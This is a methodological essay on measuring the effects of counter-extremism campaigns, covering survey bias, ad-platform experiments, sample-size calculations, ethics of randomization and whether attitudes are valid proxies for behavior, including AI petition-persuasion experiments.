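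Prisoners asked directly about their beliefs may answer insincerely. Those who hope for early release, for example, have a reason to renounce violence in front of an assessor. Comparing participants with untreated prisoners would remove only part of this bias. Both groups want to make a good impression, but a program that spends months discussing ideology also teaches participants what a reformed extremist is supposed to say, so they may get better at giving the right answers without changing their minds. Some programs for other kinds of offender use polygraphs, but Lewis and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend them.

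Staff who rate their own clients bring biases. A mentor who has spent a year with someone will want to see improvement, and may need to show it to a funder. But the bias doesn't always favor success. Lewis and colleagues report that staff can be reluctant to close cases. Fear of blame may be one reason, though they don't say so, since a caseworker can avoid the risk of declaring someone safe by keeping the file open.

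A lower risk score may be weak evidence that a participant has become less likely to commit violence, even if staff rate honestly. Neyroud and colleagues summarize a review that found fairly weak links between radicalization and some of the factors central to risk assessments. The factors with the strongest links also predict ordinary crime. A counselor could therefore improve a participant's score on several weak predictors with little effect on the chance of violence.

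### Case records and independent ratings

Good records can reduce some of these problems. Lewis and colleagues found that case notes help staff record relevant information, and that case conferences, where several agencies discuss a client, let them check whether an account is plausible. If a participant tells a mentor that he has cut off his old friends, a police officer at the meeting may know that he saw them last week. Checking is easiest when the notes contain details somebody else could verify, such as "started a job on March 3 and missed the April rally", rather than impressions such as "seems more open".

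An evaluator could then remove the dates from the notes, shuffle those from the beginning and end of each case, and ask two outsiders to rate them without knowing which were supposed to look better. The raters' disagreements would show how subjective the scale is. ISD did a small version of this in its pilot, where two of its researchers coded each conversation and a third checked the coding blind. That is better than asking providers to grade their own work, though all three researchers belonged to the organization that ran the pilot.

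Outside raters still see only what the staff wrote down. They may also disagree about what counts as progress, and Lewis and colleagues found little consensus on how to interpret changes in clients. A participant who starts arguing with his mentor may be hardening his views or speaking honestly for the first time. Even when everyone agrees that he has changed, the records can't show that the program caused the change. Controlled studies in fields that have been evaluated for longer, such as mentoring to prevent other kinds of violence, have produced mixed results.

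### Community events and pro-ISIS tweets

Sympathizers may also conceal their views from the public. In *Countering Violent Extremism and Radical Rhetoric*, Mitts (2021) studied 78 community engagement events that the US Department of Homeland Security held in American cities between 2014 and 2016. Afterward, Twitter users near an event posted slightly less pro-ISIS content. Mitts concludes that ISIS sympathizers were avoiding detection rather than giving up their views.

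The study covers 30,358 US accounts that either spread ISIS propaganda or followed an account that did. Software scored their tweets for sympathy with ISIS and three related subjects, and Mitts combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1. She then used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change among users near an event with the change among users elsewhere over the same weeks. According to her online appendix, the index fell by 0.006 more near the events than elsewhere in the first week, and by 0.005 more over 30 days. These are falls of 3% to 4% relative to the average score of about 0.155.

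There is reasonable evidence that the events caused the fall. A national news story would have affected both groups. Mitts found no effect when pretending that the events had happened two weeks earlier, or in places where they hadn't. The effect was similar when the comparison included only cities that held an event at some point, and a little smaller when Mitts matched users who had posted similar content beforehand.

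The main assumption is that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the events. As far as the data can show, their trends matched in the three weeks before the events, but over 30 days they differed significantly, by about 0.0002 a day. If the gap was already closing at that rate, that could explain about a quarter of the first week's effect and most of the effect over a month.

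It is also unclear how the events could have influenced so many people so quickly. Many were meetings with officials and community representatives, and one newsletter describes speakers in Colorado discussing how to protect houses of worship. Few ISIS sympathizers can have attended, and it isn't obvious how the rest would have heard about the events within a week. Most of the users may not have been sympathizers. More than 99% of the wider sample from which Mitts drew them were followers of ISIS activists, and those followers included curious citizens and opponents of ISIS. The index also rises when people discuss the Syrian war, so some of the fall could come from people who just tweeted less about Syria.

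The evidence that users hid is weaker than the evidence that they posted less. Mitts reports that they changed their profile pictures and screen names, but the screen-name estimates in the appendix are not statistically significant. The two-week estimate for profile pictures is a rise of 1.5 percentage points relative to users elsewhere, but only because the users elsewhere changed their pictures less often. Users near the events changed theirs about as often as before. Mentions of Telegram, a more private messaging service, rose by roughly one tweet in a thousand after three weeks.

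The most useful evidence is which accounts users followed. After 30 days, users near the events followed about as many ISIS propaganda accounts as before, while users elsewhere followed about 0.4 fewer on average, perhaps because Twitter was suspending those accounts. If the events had deradicalized people, users nearby should have unfollowed propagandists faster than users elsewhere.

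## Why is it hard to credit a campaign with a change?

When an ISIS sympathizer posts less after a campaign, he may have lost interest anyway, lost his account or heard from a different charity. Advertisers have the same problem when someone buys shoes after seeing an ad. They have far more data than counter-extremism researchers and have run thousands of randomized tests, so they can check how wrong the estimates from non-randomized methods are.

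### Interest that fades on its own

Redirect ads reach people on the day they search for extremist material, when their interest is probably at a peak. A study of the German counterspeech group #ichbinhier ("I am here") gives an idea of how much activity falls after such a peak. The group's 35,000 or so members worked together to answer hateful comments under roughly two news articles a day on Facebook. The group couldn't cover every article its organizers considered, so Sonntag (2019), in *Social Norms and Xenophobia*, compared people who had been active under the chosen articles with people who had been active under similar articles the group had considered but not chosen.

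The chance of being active on the article's topic then fell in both groups, by 17.5 percentage points under the runners-up, where the counterspeakers never intervened, and by 27.9 points under the chosen articles. A before-and-after study would have attributed the whole 27.9 points to the counterspeakers, although the comparison supports only about 10. Sonntag suggests that activity fell in both groups because people had satisfied their desire to give an opinion. The study also included only people who had just been active, which would itself produce a fall.

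The solution is to select the control group by the same trigger, and at the same moment, as the group that sees the campaign. For redirect ads, a computer would randomly decide after each search whether to show the ad. Ordinary users of the same age and location would be a poor control group, because nothing had just raised their interest in the subject.

### Ad systems that choose their audience

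An ad platform shows an ad to only some of the target audience. Facebook holds an auction for each ad space, and the winner depends on the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and a prediction of whether the user will respond. People who spend more time online also see more ads and do more of other things online. People who see an ad would therefore differ from those who don't even if the ad had no effect.

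In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether statistics can remove this difference. They used 663 randomized ad tests on Facebook, whose control groups showed each ad's true effect. Then they ignored the control groups and compared people who had seen each ad with people who could have seen it but hadn't, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each person. One method matched people with a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. The other used machine learning to predict both that chance and people's actions. The table shows the median "lift", which is the percentage increase in an action among people who saw the ad.

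| Action | Randomized test | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For late actions, the typical machine-learning estimate was nearly five times as large as the randomized one, and the typical matching estimate was about thirteen times as large. Both methods did comparatively better when the action was rare, as extremist acts are, but Gordon and colleagues still could not measure effects reliably. They mostly blame the data, because Facebook doesn't keep the details of every auction. A charity evaluating its own campaign would have much less data.

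The errors are large because an ad's effect is so small. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 from each extra customer, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. They calculate that modest targeting could create a difference 600 times as large between people who see the ad and people who don't, assuming targeted people are ten percentage points more likely to buy. If targeting only raises the chance from 1% to 1.1%, the difference is still about six times the ad's effect, which is enough to hide it.

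In counter-extremism, the error could make a campaign look either worse or better than it is. People whose searches trigger a redirect ad are more interested in extremism than people whose searches don't, so comparing the two groups may make the ad look harmful. Comparing people who watched the video with people who ignored it makes the campaign look more effective than it is, as in the earlier shoe-ad example.

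A **holdout group** solves this problem. Before the campaign, the platform randomly picks part of the target audience and never shows them the ad. On Facebook, the ad still competes in auctions for these people, but if it wins, they see the runner-up ad instead, so they see what they would have seen without the campaign. Facebook then compares everyone eligible in the two groups. The difference is the intent-to-treat effect, which Facebook can scale up to get the effect on the people reached.

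**Ghost ads** make the comparison more precise by removing people the ad could not have affected from both groups. The platform records each time it would have shown the ad to someone in the control group, and researchers compare only those people with the people who saw it, as in the person-level trial suggested earlier for redirect ads. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) report in *Ghost Ads* that this method costs less and measures effects more precisely than either a plain intent-to-treat comparison or showing the control group a public service announcement.

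### A/B tests that compare different audiences

Campaigners also want to know which of two ads works better, and platforms offer "A/B tests" to compare them. The platform randomly assigns which ad each person is eligible to see. But it then chooses which eligible people see the ad, and it looks for the best audience for each ad separately. Researchers call this divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, describe ads that reached different mixes of people despite having the same target audience. They ran 14 of these ads on Facebook while helping Detroit recruit staff. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for domestic violence officers, but only 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers. Facebook gave them figures for only a few traits, such as gender, so the audiences may have differed more in ways they couldn't see.

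Divergent delivery is common in A/B tests. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 A/B tests and 3,204 tests with holdout groups at Meta, where most of them work. In the A/B tests, 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference, compared with 0.16% in the holdout tests. They say divergent delivery is intentional, because advertisers want to know how each ad will perform with the audience the system finds for it.

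That is reasonable for a charity that will keep using the same platform, but not for one that wants to learn which message persuades. Suppose an ad about loneliness brings a counseling service more contacts than an ad about guilt. The loneliness ad may be better written, or the platform may have shown it to lonelier people. The ads about isolation in Moonshot's Canadian pilot may have had a high click-through rate for the same reasons.

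With a separate holdout group for each ad, researchers can correctly measure each ad's effect on its own audience, but they still can't fairly compare the ads because the audiences differ. For the same reason, an unrelated ad is a poor control if researchers compare only the people who saw each ad. The shoe ad in the earlier example works as a control because researchers compare everyone assigned to one ad with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they saw it.

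Braun and Schwartz say that experimenters can't switch off divergent delivery. Burtch and colleagues reply that experimenters can greatly reduce it by giving both ads the same objective, target audience, budget and bidding rules, and by fixing where the ads appear. They found no sign of imbalance in 20 tests set up this way, even in the detailed user profiles that Meta uses to target ads. This is encouraging, but 20 tests are few, and outside researchers can't see those profiles to check their own tests for imbalance.

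### News, removals and other campaigns

In Sonntag's data, the share of hateful comments jumped after the August 2017 terrorist attack in Barcelona. A campaign launched the next day would have seemed to succeed as the anger subsided. A control group observed over the same weeks removes this problem. But news can also change how well a message works, so a trial in a quiet month may not show how well the message would work in the weeks after an attack.

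Account removals are harder to deal with. If a platform purges extremist accounts for its own reasons, both groups should lose about the same share. But a campaign can also cause removals, for example when counterspeakers report the people they argue with. Sonntag repeated the analysis with only the people who stayed active afterward and got similar results. That makes removals a less likely explanation but doesn't rule them out, because the intervention may have influenced who stayed.

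A more cautious evaluator would keep everyone in the analysis and try extreme assumptions about the missing people. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and after the campaign 100 in the control group still post hate, compared with 85 in the treatment group. If another 20 people in the treatment group lost their accounts, the true number for that group could be anywhere from 85 to 105, so the campaign may have reduced hate or slightly increased it.

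It is also hard to credit one campaign when others reach the same people. A man who leaves a neo-Nazi group may have seen a charity's video, received a message from a former member and attended a police program, and the people behind each could count him as a success. In a randomized trial of the video, the control group would still have access to the other two. The trial would therefore measure what the video adds to the other two, which is what a funder needs to know, but not what it could do alone.

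To separate the effects of two campaigns, researchers can randomize who receives each one. With 40,000 people, 10,000 would receive the first campaign, 10,000 the second, 10,000 both and 10,000 neither. Researchers can then estimate each campaign's average effect by comparing the 20,000 people who received it with the 20,000 who didn't, so testing both campaigns requires no more people than testing one.

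In advertising, *Multibrand geographic experiments* (2016) extended this idea by pooling 30 brands, which made the margin of error for their average return about 5.5 times smaller than for a single brand. Pooling 30 small counter-extremism campaigns could similarly show whether such campaigns work on average, but not which ones work. Their organizers would have to agree on a common outcome and let someone else decide where each campaign ran.

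### Spillover and randomization by region

If someone in the treatment group shares a video with a friend in the control group, the friend may change too. This shrinks the difference between the groups and makes the video look less effective than it is. The Nigerian trial addressed this by assigning clusters of connected accounts to the same group, but many campaigners don't have the data to map such connections.

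Researchers can randomize regions instead of individuals, running the ads in some cities and not in others. If friends mostly live in the same city, most of the spillover from people who see the ads to their friends stays inside the treatment group and counts toward the campaign's effect.

As in the Burkina Faso trial, which randomized whole villages, there are fewer units to compare, so the results are less precise. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) notes that targeting by zip code could give more statistical power than the usual randomization by whole market. But smaller areas have more friendships across their borders, so the added precision comes with more spillover. Extremist communities also often span a country or several countries, and no regional design can keep a sympathizer in Ohio from forwarding a video to one in Oregon.

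The same work suggests randomizing when each person sees an ad, so that researchers can compare people with themselves. This suits effects that fade quickly. If a video changes someone's mind for good, its effect will continue into the weeks meant to serve as the control.

### How many people a trial needs

Even a perfectly randomized trial may be too small to be useful. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 field experiments, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. An interval that wide could easily leave an advertiser unable to tell whether a campaign had lost half the money spent on it or earned a healthy profit.

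Purchases vary so much that a campaign's effect on them is hard to detect. In the typical retail campaign in their working paper, customers spent $7 on average over two weeks, with a standard deviation of $75. To return 25%, the ads had to raise average spending by just 35 cents. A trial with 200,000 people would miss that effect 74% of the time, and any estimate that passed the test for significance would be at least 1.6 times the true value. Small trials that report success therefore tend to exaggerate the effect.

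Rare acts are even more variable than purchases. The standard deviation of sales was about ten times the average, but for an act that one person in 10,000 commits, it is 100 times the average. Suppose a message halves the number of people who commit such an act. Researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If *p₁* is the share who commit the act in the control group and *p₂* the share in the message group, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

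7.85 × (*p₁* + *p₂*) ÷ (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With *p₁* = 0.0001 and *p₂* = 0.00005, each group needs about 470,000 people. About 47 people in the control group and 23 or 24 in the message group would then commit the act, so the trial's result would depend on about 70 people.

This assumes that the message reaches everyone assigned to it. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (2018) includes the share of people reached in its sample-size calculations, and that share greatly affects the sample size needed.

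| Share of the message group reached | Fall in the act across the whole group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 470,000 |
| 50% | 25% | 2.2 million |
| 10% | 5% | 61 million |
| 2.4% | 1.2% | 1.1 billion |

Halving the reach halves the difference between the groups, which by itself quadruples the number of people required. The number rises slightly further because more people in the message group now commit the act, which adds random variation. The last row uses the click-through rate of the white supremacism ads in the 2019 redirect campaign. At that rate, a trial would need 1.1 billion people in each group, or about a quarter of the world's population in total.

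Ghost ads would help in some of these cases. If the platform shows the ad to half the message group and records which half of the control group would have seen it, researchers need 470,000 people in each of those halves, so they would have to assign about 940,000 people to each group instead of 2.2 million. Ghost ads don't help with the last row, because a platform can record who would have seen an ad but not who would have clicked on it.

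### Newcomers to hateful forums on Reddit

When a trial would be too large or difficult, researchers often use existing data. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) studied people whose first comment in one of 104 hateful Reddit forums contained hate speech. They formed 16,513 sets of three similar newcomers. In each set, one had received a reply with counterspeech, one a different kind of reply, and one no reply. A language model identified the hate speech and counterspeech.

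Newcomers who received counterspeech were 2.0 percentage points less likely to post in another thread in the same forum, while those who received a hateful reply were 3.1 points more likely to do so. Hickey and colleagues suggest that many newcomers are only casually interested in the ideas and are easily discouraged.

This study is some evidence that arguing with newcomers to extremist communities does not make them dig in much, though many people have worried that arguing with extremists has that effect. It covers ordinary replies in the forums where hateful communities gather, while most experiments have tested researchers' own messages on mainstream platforms. The result held when Hickey and colleagues changed the matching method and the threshold for counting a reply as counterspeech.

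However, the study doesn't establish that the replies caused newcomers to leave. Hickey and colleagues matched people on 13 features, including the meaning and tone of their comment, how busy the thread was and how active they had been on Reddit. They didn't know why some newcomers got an argument and others got no reply. Some newcomers may have been passing visitors whose comments read like clumsy provocations. Other users might be more likely to challenge these visitors, who would seldom come back anyway. A comment that provokes objections may also lead a moderator to ban its author. Gordon and colleagues adjusted for thousands of features and their estimates were still off by several times the true effect, so a hidden difference between newcomers could easily account for 2 points.

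One of the 13 features the researchers matched on was each comment's score, which is its positive votes minus its negative ones. Votes can only arrive after the newcomer posts, though the researchers write that no feature contains information from after that point. A sharp reply may influence the votes, so matching on the score could hide part of the effect or create a false one.

Sonntag's study didn't assign anyone at random either, but it is more convincing because there is a known reason why some commenters encountered counterspeech and others didn't. The German group had to choose between similar articles, and the people commenting under them could hardly have predicted its choice. In the weeks before, commenters who encountered the group and those who didn't had posted or liked the same average number of hateful comments. Over the next two weeks, those who encountered it were 5.3 percentage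 points less likely to write or like a hateful comment in a given week, from a starting level of about 25%. After that, the effect mostly disappeared.

Neither study can show whether people changed their beliefs. Sonntag found no sign that they moved to news pages where the group was absent, but couldn't see private messages or activity on other platforms. Hickey and colleagues didn't track what newcomers did elsewhere on Reddit or on other sites.

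A trial on Reddit is feasible. Researchers could detect hateful first comments as they appear and randomly choose which ones receive a reply. Because many newcomers continue to post, detecting a fall of 2 percentage points in that share would take at most about 9,800 newcomers per group.

### When random assignment seems wrong

Practitioners object that they can't refuse help to a young man who talks about an attack just to give researchers a control group. Braddock adds that most counter-extremism research is done in real-world settings, where researchers can't assign people at random, and that any benefit should go to everyone in a study. Research on at-risk communities can also lead the authorities to treat people in those communities as criminals.

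The objection to withholding help from a holdout group is decisive in urgent cases, which a trial should exclude. It is much weaker for advertising, since no campaign can afford to show its ads to everyone, and people in the holdout group keep access to every existing service. The objection also holds only if the help works. Some counter-narratives appear to have made attitudes worse, so the people left out may be better off.

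Excluding everyone at high risk makes a trial much harder to run, because they are the people it could study most efficiently. If one person in 100 would commit the act, rather than one in 10,000, a trial of a message that halves that number needs only about 4,700 people per group.

When a program has more applicants than places, **a waiting list** is a good compromise. Staff help the urgent cases immediately and draw lots to decide the order in which everyone else starts. Staff can then compare people who have started with people still waiting. Both groups volunteered, so the comparison isn't distorted by volunteers being readier to change than other people. The lottery suggested earlier for Counter Conversations would have worked much the same way.

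Braddock recommends a related design called switching replications. Group A receives counseling while Group B waits, and then they swap, with Group A serving as the control group in the second phase. The second comparison works poorly if counseling has lasting benefits, because Group A keeps its gains while Group B catches up. The evaluator could then see no difference between the groups and wrongly conclude that the second round had failed. The first comparison is reliable if the groups are assigned at random, but it ends when Group B starts counseling, so it can't show whether the benefits last for years. People who know they are waiting may also put off changing, which would make the program look better than it is.

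**A staggered rollout** applies the same idea to places. A government that can afford to open a helpline in five of its 20 regions each year could draw lots for the order. In the first year, it would compare five regions with the 15 still waiting, and all 20 would get the same national news. Officials will be tempted to start where extremism is worst, but those regions may improve simply because they began at an unusually bad point.

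**Comparing regions that were not chosen by lottery** is the weakest of these alternatives. Regions that choose to run a campaign may have more money, more worried officials or a recent attack. Researchers can use several years of earlier data to check whether the regions were following similar trends, but not whether something else changed when the campaign began.

For counseling services, randomizing the invitation avoids most of the ethical problem. Anyone who asks for help gets it without waiting, but only a random half of the people who search for extremist material see an ad for the service. Researchers then compare everyone who could have seen the ad with everyone in the other half. If few people respond to the ad, the trial will need a very large audience.

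## Do clicks, comments and attitudes stand in for behavior?

The behavior that counter-extremism campaigns hope to change is so rare that a trial might need millions of people to detect an effect on it. Evaluators therefore measure a proxy, an outcome that is easier to observe and stands in for the one that matters. Dalessandro, Hook and colleagues explain that advertisers selling cars and cruises often have too few purchases to judge an ad by, so they also use a proxy, most commonly clicks. A proxy is useful if the campaigns that change it most also change the real outcome most. Researchers seldom check whether this is true, and those who have checked disagree about it.

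### From displays to offline behavior

The table lists the usual outcomes in rough order of their distance from violence, with the most distant first.

| Outcome | What evaluators can't tell from it |
|---|---|
| Displays | Whether anyone looked at the ad |
| Clicks | Whether people knew what they were clicking on |
| Viewing time | Whether viewers agreed with the video or watched it to mock it |
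| Comments | What the silent majority of viewers thought |
| Agreement with the message | Whether viewers already agreed, or think any differently about the extremist group |
| Attitude scales | Whether people answered honestly and will act on their answers |
| Stated intentions | Whether people will follow through |
| Online behavior | Whether people moved to another platform or to private messages |
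| Offline behavior | What people did without anyone noticing |

Clicks can overstate or understate an ad's effect. People may click on a redirect ad because they mistake it for ISIS material, and an ad can affect people who never click. In a Yahoo ad experiment described by the NZ Herald, 78% of the extra sales came from people who had never clicked on an ad, and 93% of the sales took place in physical stores.

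Comments are an ambiguous measure because platforms count a thank-you note and a threat against the speaker equally as "engagement." Munir Zamir, in a chapter of *Introducing 2022 GIFCT Working Group Outputs* (Saltman, 2022), notes that likes, shares, displays and click-through rates have become known as "vanity" metrics. Zamir wants evaluators to examine the sentiment behind engagement and follow people for longer, and doubts that these campaigns should aim for the largest possible audience. But hostile comments can also be a good sign, as they may have been for ExitUSA.

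Agreement with the message is closer to the goal but can still be a poor guide. In the trial by Bélanger and colleagues, people came to agree with the counter-narratives, but their views on extremism did not clearly change. Someone can accept that killing civilians is wrong and still believe the group doesn't do it.

The order in the table is approximate. A click on a link to book a counseling session may be better evidence than a stated intention to seek counseling, because the click is a step toward getting help.

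### What makes a proxy valid

People who say they reject a violent group are probably less likely to visit its forum than people who support it. Researchers often use this kind of correlation among individuals to justify measuring attitudes instead of behavior. But attitudes can stand in for behavior only if a message's effect on attitudes predicts its effect on behavior, and does so across different messages.

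Suppose researchers randomly assign 3,000 people to see no video, Video A or Video B, with 1,000 people in each condition. They then ask everyone whether they reject the violent group, and record who visits its forum over the next month.

| | Reject the group | Visit the forum, among those who reject it | Visit the forum, among the rest | Visit the forum, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
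| Video A | 70% | 21% | 50% | 30% |
| Video B | 50% | 2% | 50% | 26% |

In all three groups, people who reject the violent group visit its forum much less often than the rest, so attitudes and behavior are correlated among individuals. After Video A, 200 more people say they reject the group, but half of them still visit the forum, just as they would have without the video. Video B changes no opinions, but it shows people who already reject the group how to block its forum on their phones, and visits fall by 4 percentage points. An evaluator who measured only attitudes would choose Video A, even though only Video B reduces visits.

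Using the correlation between attitudes and behavior to predict a video's effect would look more scientific but still be a mistake. Without a video, people who reject the group are 40 percentage points less likely to visit the forum than people who don't. Video A raises the share who reject the group by 20 points, so the predicted fall in visits is 0.20 × 40 = 8 points, but visits don't actually fall.

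Statisticians have a strict condition for making such a prediction, called surrogacy. Among people with the same background and the same value of the proxy, the outcome must not depend on which message they received. If *Y* is the outcome, *S* the proxy, *X* a person's background and *W* the message, the condition is:

P(*Y* | *S*, *X*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*, *X*)

When this condition holds, a message can affect the outcome only by changing the proxy, so researchers can calculate its effect on the outcome from its effect on the proxy. Both videos violate the condition. Among people who reject the group, 10% visit the forum if they saw no video, 21% if they saw Video A and 2% if they saw Video B.

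### A test with vaccinations

*Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2026) measured both proxies for vaccination and vaccination itself in the same 5,324 people. Earlier studies had compared intentions in one population with behavior in another, so any mismatch could have come from differences between the populations. In early 2022, the researchers encouraged Swedish adults to get a COVID-19 booster within 30 days. They randomly offered some participants a reward for doing so: $20, a 1% chance of $2,000, a $20 donation to charity, or a choice among the three. All participants then said whether they intended to get the booster and saw a link to information on booking an appointment. National records showed who got vaccinated over the next 22 months.

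In the control group, people who intended to get the booster were 42 percentage points more likely to have it by the end than people who didn't intend to. Many researchers would take that as proof that intention is a good proxy. The table shows how each reward changed the proxies and the vaccination rate, in percentage points compared with no reward.

| Reward | Intention | Click on the link | Vaccinated within 30 days | Vaccinated within 22 months |
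|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | +2.5 | +3.7 | +13.0 | +8.6 |
| Lottery | −0.5 | +2.8 | +8.5 | +7.2 |
| Donation | −4.0 | +2.0 | +4.7 | +0.6 |
| Choice of the three | +3.3 | +3.7 | +10.9 | +6.8 |

Three of the four rewards produced a lasting rise in vaccination, but none significantly raised intentions to get the booster, and the donation lowered them. The rewards mostly worked by making people who already intended to get the booster more likely to follow through, which violates the surrogacy condition. Clicks were a better guide. They rose for every reward, and the order of the four rewards was the same by clicks as by vaccination within 30 days, but the increases in clicks were much too small to reflect the effects on vaccination. Statistical adjustment didn't fix the survey measures. For the $20 reward, the adjusted estimate based on intentions was a long-run rise in vaccination of 1.2 points,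 compared with an actual rise of 8.6.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that intentions also failed to rank the rewards reliably, but that is less certain. Intentions did put the donation last, and the effects on intentions and on long-run vaccination correlate at about 0.86 across the four rewards. With only four rewards, the 95% interval runs from −0.57 to nearly 1, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

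The trial was also a hard test of intentions as a stand-in for behavior, because a payment gives people a reason to act without changing their opinion of the vaccine. A counter-narrative is supposed to change opinions, so a survey might capture more of its effect. An ad for an exit program is more like the payment, because it helps people do something they may already want to do.

### The petition experiments

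The most direct evidence on AI persuasion comes from the petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Its two experiments involved 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. An AI system tried to persuade each person in the treatment group to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, animal welfare or electoral reform. The control group talked to an AI system about something neutral. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address, and they could stop at any point.

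| | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses analyzed | 8,000 | 9,950 |
| Effect on signing | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Versions compared | 15 (five AI models, each with three sets of instructions) | 8 persuasion strategies |
| Correlation between effects on support and on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 95% interval for that correlation | −0.47 to 0.55 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

The conversations also increased financial support for the organization behind the petition. In the September experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus to the organization, and the treatment group gave £0.08 more on average. When offered the chance to switch the money they had raised to another charity, they were also 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organization. In March, the treatment group was 6.1 points more likely to direct a £0.25 allocation to the organization.

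Support for the petitions also rose, so someone who measured only attitudes would have correctly concluded that the conversations worked, but could have misjudged which version was best at getting people to sign. The clearest example was the instruction to provide facts about the issue. In September, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other instructions, but it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13. In March, providing facts was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes, but it had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan to sign raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the AI system combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

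Self-reported learning followed the same pattern. Versions that participants said taught them more tended to have larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 in September and 0.85 in March. The corresponding correlations with signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that findings about attitudes "may generalize poorly to behaviour". The warning is fair, but the near-zero correlations can't show that attitudes are a useless proxy, because each version counts as only one data point, however many people took part. Pooling the two experiments gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. If the true correlation were 0.5, attitude measures would still be a rough but helpful guide to behavior, and researchers would need about 29 versions to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

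The effects on signing also varied little, which makes any correlation harder to find. In March, the strongest strategy's effect was only 7.5 points larger than the weakest's. Roughly a third of the variation was probably noise, since the statistical test for differences among the strategies gave 22.4 and chance alone would give about 7 on average. That noise would weaken the correlation even if attitudes were a perfect proxy.

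The result about facts is stronger evidence than the correlations, because it comes from comparing large groups and appeared in both experiments. A campaigner who relied on attitudes in March could have chosen the worst strategy for collecting signatures, though even that strategy had about two-thirds of the best one's effect. Choosing the wrong proxy would do more damage where some messages work and others do nothing or backfire, as may be true of counter-narratives.

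### Persuading opponents and mobilizing supporters

The mismatch may arise partly because attitudes and signing changed in different people. Support rose mainly among participants who had not already backed the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. A few good facts can make an opponent less hostile without persuading him to sign, whereas a supporter may need only a request and a convenient link.

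Hackenburg and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. They checked whether the pattern arose because supporters' attitudes had little room to rise on a seven-point scale, and found that this didn't explain it.

The same distinction applies to counter-extremism. A video meant to convince ISIS sympathizers that the group is cruel is an attempt to persuade opponents. If it works, an attitude survey might detect the change long before anyone behaves differently. An ad that tells a disillusioned neo-Nazi where to get help mobilizes someone who already agrees. The eight people who contacted ExitUSA during the 2016 pilot seem to have been in this position, so a survey of their attitudes before and after the videos might have shown no change.

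Evaluators could learn much more by surveying people's views before the campaign and reporting attitudes and behavior separately for supporters and opponents. Most evaluations of online campaigns have lacked this baseline survey, and the people who most need help may refuse to answer it.

Evaluators of harmful persuasion risk overlooking mobilization. A recruiter doesn't have to convert anyone if enough people already sympathize with the cause and only need encouragement to act. A test that measures average attitudes could therefore find no effect even while an AI system was pushing sympathizers to act. However, signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether AI systems could mobilize people for something dangerous.

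### The case for measuring attitudes

The best evidence that attitudes can stand in for behavior comes from a much larger body of research. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compares effects within 317 studies, which tested 22 ways of varying a message. The relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this review as evidence that effects on attitudes and behavior do not always correspond, but the similarity is its main finding.

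The two results are compatible. Averaging over hundreds of studies removes much of the noise that obscures a comparison of eight or 15 versions. The similarity may also partly reflect small effects, since a change in wording that barely affects any outcome will look much the same on every measure. And even a proxy that is right on average can lead a charity choosing between two videos to pick the wrong one.

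A separate study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI systems beat elite debaters, also found agreement between attitudes and behavior. AI systems changed attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers did. When both asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI system raised the average donation by 14.7 pence more than the fundraisers did.

Measuring attitudes would therefore have predicted who would raise more money. But this is a single comparison, and the AI system didn't use the same approach for both tasks. It gave people facts about the issue when trying to change attitudes, and facts about what a donation would achieve when asking for money. The researchers chose the second approach because the petition experiments suggested it would be better at getting people to act.

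### Behavior that doesn't last

Immediate behavior is only a proxy for lasting change. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI system or the fundraisers. In the Swedish trial, the charity donation mainly led people to get the booster sooner, and the control group caught up within about two months.

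The same thing happens in advertising. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, analyzed 432 randomized tests of Google display ads. After the campaigns ended, the gain in website visits shrank in 32% of cases, which suggests that the ads had partly brought forward visits people would have made anyway. The gain kept growing in 58% of cases. An evaluator who stopped measuring on the last day of a campaign could therefore overstate or understate its effect.

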